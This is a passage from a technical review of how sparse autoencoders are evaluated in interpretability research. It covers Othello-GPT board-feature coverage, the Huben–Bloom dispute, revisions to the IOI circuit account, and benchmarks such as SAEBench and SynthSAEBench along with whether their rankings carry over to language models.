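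Comparing losses can show whether a different dictionary scores better on the training objective than the correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes this comparison on artificial data. The researchers knew the true features, so they could build an SAE with exactly the right encoder and decoder. When they allowed fewer active latents than the number of features usually present, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than the correct one because it mixed features together. More training would not have helped, since the correct features scored worse on the objective.

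For Othello, researchers could give an SAE one fixed latent for each possible state of each square, pointing in the probe's direction, and train the other latents around them. If this SAE had a lower loss than an ordinary one of the same size, ordinary training would have missed a better solution that includes the squares. If it had a higher loss, the training objective would be the more likely reason for the mismatch. The fixed latents would need good encoders for a fair comparison, because a latent with the right direction can still activate at the wrong times.

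The objective also depends on the scale of the activations. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied SAEs trained near a network's output, where the final linear map amplifies some directions more than others. If the map multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error after the map as an equal error along the second. Training will then mostly reduce error along the amplified direction.

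Xiao and Wilson made artificial activations by adding two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, and applied unequal scaling of this kind. They scored recovery by pairing the learned directions with the true ones and averaging the cosine similarities. SAEs scored 0.50 when trained on the scaled activations and 0.84 when the researchers undid the scaling first. But when the features were sparse in the output coordinates to begin with, removing the scaling lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. In every comparison, the two versions of the activations contained the same information, because each could be converted exactly into the other. An SAE can therefore miss a feature because of the coordinates used to represent the activations. For a real network, nobody knows in advance which coordinates are best.

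Longer training can help separate this effect from unfinished training. In one of Xiao and Wilson's comparisons on language models, training longer reduced the reconstruction gap between the two kinds of coordinates from 0.0198 to 0.0016. Most of that gap therefore came from unfinished training rather than from a lasting effect of the objective.

We also can't expect an SAE to isolate a property that the network doesn't represent at the layer being studied. The edits that Baldwin and others made to Othello-GPT's activations are good evidence that the network uses information about what each square contains.

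An Othello network may still use its board representation mainly at certain layers. One reader of Huben's post reported from editing experiments that an Othello network mostly used this representation in the middle layers, although probes became more accurate in later ones. Another reader had trained SAEs on Li and colleagues' network. More of the latents in the middle layers represented what was on a single square, while latents in later layers usually represented combinations of neighboring squares. Huben's first SAE took its input from layer 6 of 8, and his later ones did best at layers 2 and 3, which fits both reports.

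An edit that has no effect is ambiguous too. Zhang also trained transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, and edited them at one point in a game where the opponent had a disc on square 8. When Zhang switched off nine fifth-layer latents whose rules concern that square, the probability of a move that would be legal only without the disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same kind of edit in the third and fourth layers left the probability below 0.1%. Zhang suggests that later layers may have restored the information, or that other latents in the same layer may have compensated for the missing ones. In either case, the lack of an effect wouldn't show that the network didn't use the information at those layers.

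A list can also include the right fact in the wrong terms, as when the first probes of Othello-GPT used the labels "black" and "white". Evidence for such a mistake should come from tests that don't involve the SAE, such as a linear probe that does much better with new labels. Huben already used labels relative to the player to move, so that mistake doesn't explain his result. Single squares could still be the wrong terms if the network works mainly with lines of discs.

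The remaining possibility is that the score is too strict. Suppose even a sound SAE would match a true unit only 30% of the time, instead of 90%. In the table's example, a failure would then lower the probability that the SAE is sound only from 0.5 to 0.44, which is hardly worth reporting. One way to check is to fit a sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use only a handful of latents. If three latents together identify a property that none of them identifies alone, the SAE has the information in a fairly simple form. The limit matters because a probe with access to all the latents could recover almost any decodable property from an SAE that reconstructs well.

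The best Othello SAEs also did much better on board reconstruction, which combines latents, than on coverage. This suggests that coverage alone is a strict test of whether an SAE has preserved the board state. But the objective may have favored latents for combinations of discs, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison of losses is needed to tell whether dividing up the squares lowers the loss.

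### The dispute over Huben's result

Several of these explanations came up in the comments on Huben's post. The interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the categories a network uses to represent its input. In his view, the appeal of SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody expected. Researchers can fairly demand that an SAE find the true features in toy data, because they know what those features are. For Othello-GPT, they knew only that a probe could read the squares, and Bloom thought it was a stretch to conclude from this that the squares were true features.

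He also argued that what an SAE should find depends on how the network computes its moves, which nobody could yet describe well. Even if the network did represent a property A, he added, the L1 penalty would favor latents for more specific cases, such as "A and B", over a latent for A itself. Bloom pointed out that this second argument can be tested, because it implies that small combinations of latents should be good classifiers of the squares.

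Bloom did expect one kind of property, "this square is a legal move", to have its own latents, because the network has to predict legal moves. Huben had also looked for these and found several latents that classified legal moves fairly well. But some of them represented empty squares, and did well only because many empty squares are legal moves. So it isn't clear that the SAE had found even the property that Bloom considered most likely. This is a better reason to doubt the SAE than the missing squares are, because there was less disagreement about whether the network would represent legal moves.

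Huben, who posts under the name Robert Aizi, agreed that the network might have another ontology, but he thought this was part of what made the result interesting. If a network has one description of the board that people can understand and another that is alien to them, an SAE might find many interpretable latents and still miss the description people could use. He asked what would happen if the same were true of an artificial general intelligence that people were trying to interpret.

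Huben said he was trying to show by example that an SAE can find interpretable latents and still miss a human-readable description that exists. One example is enough to show this, and Huben presented his result as a single demonstration. He later reworded his summary in response to Bloom, who thought it claimed too much.

The two arguments are compatible. Bloom argues that the missing squares don't show that the SAE failed to find the network's units, because squares may not be units. Huben's argument is about whether people can rely on an SAE to give them a description they would find useful. His counterexample holds even if squares aren't units, but only if the network contains the board in some real sense and the SAE is a reasonable example of the method.

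The edits to Othello-GPT support Huben's view of the network, although he didn't run any on his own, less accurate version. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a test of whether the network holds more than one copy of the board. Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square after layer 5, and the probes were 99.4% accurate. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, which were 33% accurate, no better than chance. They conclude that the network's representation of the board is unique.

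This makes a second linearly readable copy of the squares unlikely, but the network could still represent the board using other concepts unlike ours. If it stored lines of discs, removing the probe's directions for a square could stop any new linear probe from reading that square while leaving much of the information about the lines in place. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the network stores squares one by one or in combinations.

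Karvonen and colleagues successfully reconstructed the board, which largely confirms Bloom's prediction about combinations. Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, which also supports Bloom's caution about assuming that the algorithm works with single squares. Huben's original result came from one weak SAE, so it would be poor evidence that SAEs lose the board state.

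His practical worry has held up better. Even the best Othello SAE had a coverage of only about one half, and reconstructing the board required labelled positions. People who had never thought to look for squares would have no such labels. They would have to recognize the squares from latents that mostly stand for something more specific, and absorption would make this harder.

Descriptions of Huben's result differ in emphasis. Cao and colleagues cite his report among studies showing that SAEs can recover the board, but he titled it "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT".

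### How latents refined the account of the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, the hypothesis was too vague. Wang and colleagues had shown that the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal about the repeated name's position, and Makelov and colleagues used the order of the names as one of their attributes. But the network could encode position as the name's place in the sentence, the distance between its two occurrences, or whether it was the first or second name. Wang and colleagues left the question of which it uses to later work.

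Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer with their SAE for layer 5, which contains induction heads. They wrote the layer's attention output at the second occurrence of the repeated name as a sum of latents plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then switched off one latent at a time and measured the logit difference. Hundreds of latents were active at that position on at least one of 100 prompts, but only three reduced the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when switched off. Removing the unreconstructed part had little effect, so the SAE had apparently captured most of what affected the logit difference.

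The researchers did not look at text that activated the three latents until then. All three responded to repeated words, depending on where the word had appeared earlier relative to "and". Two were most important when the subject came first, as in "John and Mary", and seemed to indicate that the word had appeared just before "and". The third was important when the subject came second, and seemed to indicate that the word had appeared just after "and". The researchers therefore proposed that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

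*Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), a post by four of the same researchers, explains why earlier work had missed this. All three latents get most of their activation from a single induction head. That head's attention pattern is the same whether the name came before or after "and", so the pattern doesn't reveal the difference.

Kissane and colleagues tested the proposal without using the SAEs. They ran the model on altered prompts, took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name, and substituted them into the original run. One set of prompts had different names, extra text at the beginning, and more text between the two occurrences of the name, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The other prompts changed only the word "and". The table shows how much of the logit difference remained, where 0% is the result of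 setting those outputs to zero.

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names and two additions of text, same side of "and" | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "plus" | 68% |
| "and" replaced by "with" | 47% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" replaced by a comma | 35% |
| "and" replaced by "besides" | 33% |
| "and" replaced by "including" | 29% |

Replacing the word "and" did far more damage than changing the names, their positions in the text and the distance between them all at once. This is hard to explain if the signal is about position or distance. It also counts against the idea that the network simply records "this is the second name in the sentence", since replacing "and" doesn't change which name comes second.

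Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that the signal depends "solely" on the name's position relative to "and" is too strong. When "plus" replaced "and", more than two thirds of the logit difference remained. Some of their other latents also suggest a broader category. For example, one in layer 3 responds to repeated words that earlier stood next to "and" or "or". The network may record which side of a joining word the name was on, with "and" as the most common case. Some replacements also make odd sentences, which could account for part of the drop in logit difference.

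Ordinary IOI prompts could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because the first name always comes before "and" and the second always comes after it. Labels for "subject first" and "subject before 'and'" are therefore identical on every prompt, so a latent would get the same F1 score for both, and the supervised vectors for both would be the same. An SAE could score perfectly on the order of the names while the researchers still misunderstood what the network was recording. To tell the hypotheses apart, they needed prompts on which the two descriptions disagree.

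The latents also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads. For one path through the circuit, Kissane and colleagues divided a name mover's attention to the second name into contributions from pairs of latents. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance across 100 prompts, while all the terms involving SAE reconstruction error explained about 15%. The pairs lowered attention to the second name when it was the subject, as expected, but raised it when it was the indirect object. When the indirect object comes second, then, the heads seem to raise attention to the correct name directly as well as suppressing attention to the wrong one.

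### Revising a hypothesis after the fact

Researchers can remove almost any mismatch by rewriting the list. If they replaced every missed square with a description of a latent the SAE does have, such as a line of discs, coverage would rise towards 1 for nearly any SAE whose latents people can describe, including one trained on a random network. The score would then no longer test anything. Zhang faces a mild form of this problem when suggesting more complex properties to explain the latents that the existing list does not. The suggestion may be right, but a longer list gives each decision tree more chances to fit a latent by luck, so the new properties would have to pass tests on new games and in edits.

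Kissane and colleagues' revision was better supported. Their experiment involved no SAE, so a flaw in the SAE could not have produced the result. It used altered prompts for which the rival hypotheses predicted different results, so it could have contradicted the revision. If the signal had been about distance, the extra text would have caused the damage, and changing "and" would have had little effect.

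They also chose the latents by their effect on the logit difference rather than by their meaning. When they did the same in layers 3 and 6, the latents with the largest effects also depended on "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), by other researchers using different SAEs, gave a similar account of the circuit, including a latent at the second "John" that indicates that "and" followed the first "John". This agreement is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment on altered prompts, because two SAEs trained on the same model can share a mistake.

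The same study used this procedure on two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The heads seem to do the same job, finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and attending to what came next. The latents associated with one of them suggested that it needs a match of at least two tokens. Kissane and colleagues checked this on random repeated tokens, again without SAEs. That head's average attention to the expected token rose from below 0.3 for short matches to above 0.7 for longer ones, while the other head's was already about 0.7 for short matches. The researchers then changed a word in real text with long matches so that only one token still matched. The first head's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but the other's was still 0.43.

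If a revision shows that a property on the original list isn't a unit, the failure to match it no longer counts against the SAE, and in the earlier example the SAE's probability returns from 0.17 to 0.5. The new description's fit to a latent doesn't raise the probability further, because the researchers wrote the description to fit. The probability does rise if predictions based on the SAE's latents hold up in independent experiments, as they did for "and", or if the latents match other properties that researchers named in advance.

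## Whether the results carry over to other tasks and larger models

Scores on board games and IOI would be most useful if they predicted how well an SAE describes ordinary text. Researchers have extended the IOI editing test to a few other tasks and models and built separate benchmarks for larger language models.

### Two more editing tasks

Makelov and colleagues tried the editing test on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. They used years from 1701 to 1720 and edited the two-digit number in the outputs of seven attention heads from a known circuit for this greater-than task. After they exchanged two latents of a standard task SAE, the model's prediction matched the counterfactual one 90% of the time. Without any edit it matched 38% of the time, so the edits closed about 84% of the gap between 38% and 100%.

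Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary on IOI. The greater-than task is probably easier because little besides the year varies between prompts. An SAE could have one latent for each of the 20 years, and swapping two of them would replace most of what varies in the heads' outputs. This edit would be correct but would hardly test whether the SAE can separate one attribute from others.

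The researchers' "both" task has two attributes, the kind of animal and the sport that a child "really loved". Each prompt ends by saying that the child "really loved both". The model can reasonably continue with either the animal or the sport, so the researchers counted the animal as correct if its logit was higher than those of the other five animals in the dataset, and did the same for the nine sports. The model has four layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Unedited, it was right about the animal in 75.9% of prompts and about the sport in 85.5%.

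Copying in the last layer's activation from a prompt with a different animal made the model favor the new animal 77.1% of the time. Editing with the supervised dictionary made it do so 73% of the time, and the model still got the sport right in 82.8% of prompts. The SAEs were top-k, with 32 or 64 active latents, and were trained on the same stories as the model. Changing two to eight latents barely affected the other attribute but did not reproduce the full supervised effect.

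On IOI, top-k SAEs nearly matched the supervised dictionary, but they had only three active latents and were trained only on IOI prompts. Here, eight edits could change only a small part of the active latents, so information about the animal may have been spread over more latents than the edits could reach.

### Finding the places to edit automatically

For both tasks, someone had to know where in the model to make the edit. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated this choice to extend the test to models whose circuits nobody had studied. The method has three steps.

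1. Take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For every connection between two attention heads, estimate how much the logit difference would change if that connection carried the activation from the other prompt.
2. Compute a supervised dictionary for the heads with the largest effects, using 10,000 prompts.
3. Compare SAEs with this dictionary at the same heads, both in reconstructing the activations and in editing them.

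Measuring the effect of each connection directly would take a separate run of the model for each one. Venhoff and colleagues estimate it from the slope of the logit difference instead. If **e** is the activation that a connection carries and *L* is the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{e}_{\text{other}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{original}}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla L_{\text{original}} + \nabla L_{\text{other}}\big)$$

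One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for all connections. The estimate can be wrong if the logit difference doesn't change in proportion to the activation. The researchers therefore replaced the activations on the selected connections with averages, and dropped groups of connections where this had little effect.

The researchers also wanted to use public SAEs, most of which reconstruct the residual stream rather than the output of a single head. They run such an SAE on the residual stream and keep the active latents whose directions align best with the head's output, then fit new coefficients for those directions by least squares. This avoids training an SAE for every head, but it no longer tests the SAE as trained, because the fitted coefficients replace the encoder's values and can be negative. A poor score could therefore be partly due to the fitting.

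Venhoff and colleagues first tested the method on IOI with GPT-2 Small. The supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse on all these measures. For the subject's name and the order of the names, even 16 edits had little effect on the model's predictions. This agrees with Makelov and colleagues' results for full-distribution SAEs, although the two studies used different SAEs and chose heads differently.

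The second task requires the model to continue a repeated pattern. A prompt might contain a random sequence of tokens followed by "Mary, John, Mary, John", then the same random sequence followed by "Mary, John,", and the model should continue with "Mary". Venhoff and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, on this task. Supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three models.

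On Gemma, the SAEs' edits clearly changed the prediction in only one group of connections. In that group, their success rate rose from 0% without edits to between 40% and 50% with 16 edits. With two edits, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and one with 16,000 in about 5%. The supervised dictionary's advantage extends to a model more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Small, but the evidence comes from another task with fixed templates.

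### Benchmarks with concepts from ordinary text

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (*SAEBench*, 2025) point out that the board-game measures can't be applied to language models and that a supervised dictionary requires knowledge of each task. They combined eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Several of the tests use concepts the researchers chose in advance.

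- Sparse probing measures how accurately a linear classifier with only one or a few latents can identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.
- RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender because the two coincided in its training data. The researchers switch off latents associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier then detects profession.
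- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most relevant to one class, such as one profession, and measures whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Sparse probing resembles coverage most closely, since its single-latent version also tests whether one latent identifies a named property. But it averages each latent's activation over a passage, so it doesn't measure whether the latent activates at the right tokens.

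In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran these tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
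| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues report a sparse-probing score of 0.65 for a classifier that uses entries of the residual stream instead of latents, and a RAVEL score of 0.87 for a supervised method. The SAE does better than the network's own coordinates but worse than a supervised method, as it did for chess, Othello and most of the IOI edits.

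Other researchers compared SAEs with supervised methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression. According to Chanin, the SAE classifiers did worse when labels were few, when labels were unreliable, and when the test data differed from the training data, all conditions in which an SAE might be expected to help. Chanin says a 2025 report by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same on a safety-related task. The report's title refers to "negative results" and a decision to give SAE research lower priority.

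These comparisons are a good reason to train a probe when one has labels for a concept. They are weaker evidence about whether an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody has labelled, because training a probe requires labels. The same limit applies to the board-game results, where linear probes outscored SAEs.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. Its generated texts come from a language model told to answer instructions either normally or with elements of the concept worked in, if possible without words from the concept's definition. SAEs steered less well than simply asking for the concept in the prompt. They also did worse than steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which is almost how Makelov and colleagues compute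 their supervised vectors.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was unfair to SAEs. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The choice of latents had also mattered on IOI, where edits worked better when an algorithm chose latents using the target activation than when researchers relied on what the latents seemed to represent. In both cases, the SAE had latents that could control the model, but finding them required information that a user may not have.

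Jørgensen and Hansen also report that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. On IOI, sparser SAEs usually allowed better edits, but that test strictly limited how many latents each edit could change.

### Larger tests with planted features

Most synthetic tests have used a handful of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. The researchers gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

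The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in late 2024. It divides the latents into nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. If **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where 𝓜 is the set of group sizes. This discourages absorption. In the earlier example, the activation on "short" was the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the "S" latent were off on "short", that group's squared error would be 2 instead of 1, even if a latent in a larger group made up for it.

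The Matryoshka SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the same activations. The SAEs' score can't be compared directly with coverage, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with the nearest feature, whereas coverage looks for the best latent for each property. An SAE with perfect latents for 4,096 of the features would score 1 on their measure, although three quarters of the features would have no latent of their own.

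They argue that their benchmark gives SAEs the best possible conditions, because every activation is a sum of features along fixed directions. If a design fails here, nonlinear features can't be the cause, and there is little reason to expect the design to succeed on a real model. Success would be weaker evidence, since real models may have kinds of features that nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

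The artificial data also allow a check on the language-model benchmarks. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the planted ones. He then tested whether SAEs with better matches also scored higher on versions of the SAEBench tests. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

| Test | Rank correlation with the match to planted features |
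|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, four latents | 0.76 |
| TPP, ten latents | −0.03 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 |

Even with ten latents, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as the SAEs were trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test. Sparse probing did better on this check, but with 16 latents almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

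### Whether the same designs lead

None of these studies trained the same SAE designs on both a board-game network and a language model and compared how the designs ranked. They therefore did not measure whether designs that score higher on coverage or board reconstruction also tend to score higher on language benchmarks. Comparing results across separate studies is the best available substitute.

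| Test | Designs compared | Leading design |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and board reconstruction, chess and Othello | Standard, gated, *p*-annealing | *p*-annealing, about level with gated on coverage |
| Editing names and their order, GPT-2 Small | Standard, gated, top-k | Top-k |
| Planted features that occur independently | Top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Top-k |
| Planted features in trees | Standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | Matryoshka |
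| SAEBench on Gemma 2 2B, with 40 to 200 active latents | Seven designs | Matryoshka, on five of eight tests |

Standard SAEs do worse than the newer designs on the board-game models and on IOI, and the SAEBench results are mostly similar. All six other designs in SAEBench beat standard SAEs on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But standard SAEs with more than 200 active latents did best at sparse probing with one latent, the test most like coverage.

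Gated SAEs and *p*-annealing also compare similarly in the two settings. On Gemma, as in some chess comparisons, gated SAEs recovered more of the network's prediction loss. The *p*-annealing SAEs led on the board measures and consistently produced less absorption on Gemma. This is encouraging, but only three designs appear in both comparisons, and two unrelated tests would rank three designs in the same order one time in six. With all seven designs from SAEBench, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.79 or higher to be convincing.

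The effect of size carries over less well. On the board-game models, larger SAEs had better coverage and board reconstruction. On Gemma, absorption got worse with size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also did worse on SCR as they grew. The range of SAE sizes differed between the two settings, with up to about 65,000 latents on Gemma, and coverage does not penalize extra latents.

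Karvonen, Wright and colleagues' board-game study came out before Matryoshka SAEs, so it did not test them. Tests on artificial data give conflicting predictions of how they would do. Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered almost none of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Those features occurred independently, so there were no general and specific features for the nested groups to separate. The activations were also more crowded, with about 20 features active in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data. Which design does best evidently depends on how the features are related, and a list of pieces on squares has no trees of general and specific features.

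Rankings can change even between two language models. Matryoshka SAEs had a large advantage on SCR on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia 160M. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, rankings from the chess network, which is smaller still, may not hold for a large language model.

The language benchmarks also rank SAEs differently from one another. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs on Gemma, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, it was only 0.08. He trained each variant from three random seeds, and on several tests, including sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed. If the tests correlate this weakly, a board-game score can't be expected to predict all of them well.

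### Boards, templates and open text

The strongest reason to expect some carry-over is that sparse autoencoders have the same training objective everywhere, so training should favor merging features that occur together in text as well as on a board. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that results on their benchmark transfer to real models, because five patterns from language models reappear in their artificial data, such as good reconstruction with poor latents. But they knew these patterns beforehand, and their conclusion would be more convincing if they had used the benchmark to predict a pattern that researchers later found in a language model.

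A larger share of board properties is present at once than of most concepts in text. Up to 32 of the 768 chess properties, or about 4%, are true of a position, and about a quarter of the 128 Othello properties are true of an average board. In the artificial data designed to resemble a language model, only 0.2% of the features are active. Training an SAE to keep few latents active strongly favors representing several pieces together, so SAEs may do better on sparse concepts than their low coverage of the board suggests.

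The board scores could also overstate how well SAEs would capture rare concepts in language models. Each listed piece can stand on only a limited number of squares, and millions of games provide many examples of most combinations of piece and square. A language model may represent a great many concepts that seldom occur, and learning any one of them does little to reduce an SAE's training loss.

Researchers can list everything on a board and check which properties an SAE has missed, but no such list exists for text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with named concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. An SAE could do well on 35 classification tasks and still have no latent for most of what the model represents. Results with 113 datasets suggest that using more datasets helps reduce noise, but the choice of datasets still depends on which concepts people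 have already labelled.

Chess labels are also unambiguous. A knight is either on f3 or it isn't, so a latent that doesn't match the label is wrong about the square. Whether a review is positive, however, is sometimes a matter of judgment. A latent that separates positive from negative reviews at a different but equally sensible point would score lower, and its score would reflect the choice of labels as much as the SAE.

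IOI prompts are ordinary English, but Makelov and colleagues call their own reliance on fixed templates a major limitation. Editing names worked less well with their full-distribution SAEs than with their task SAEs, so a good score for a task SAE may not carry over to an SAE trained on general text, even with the same model and task.
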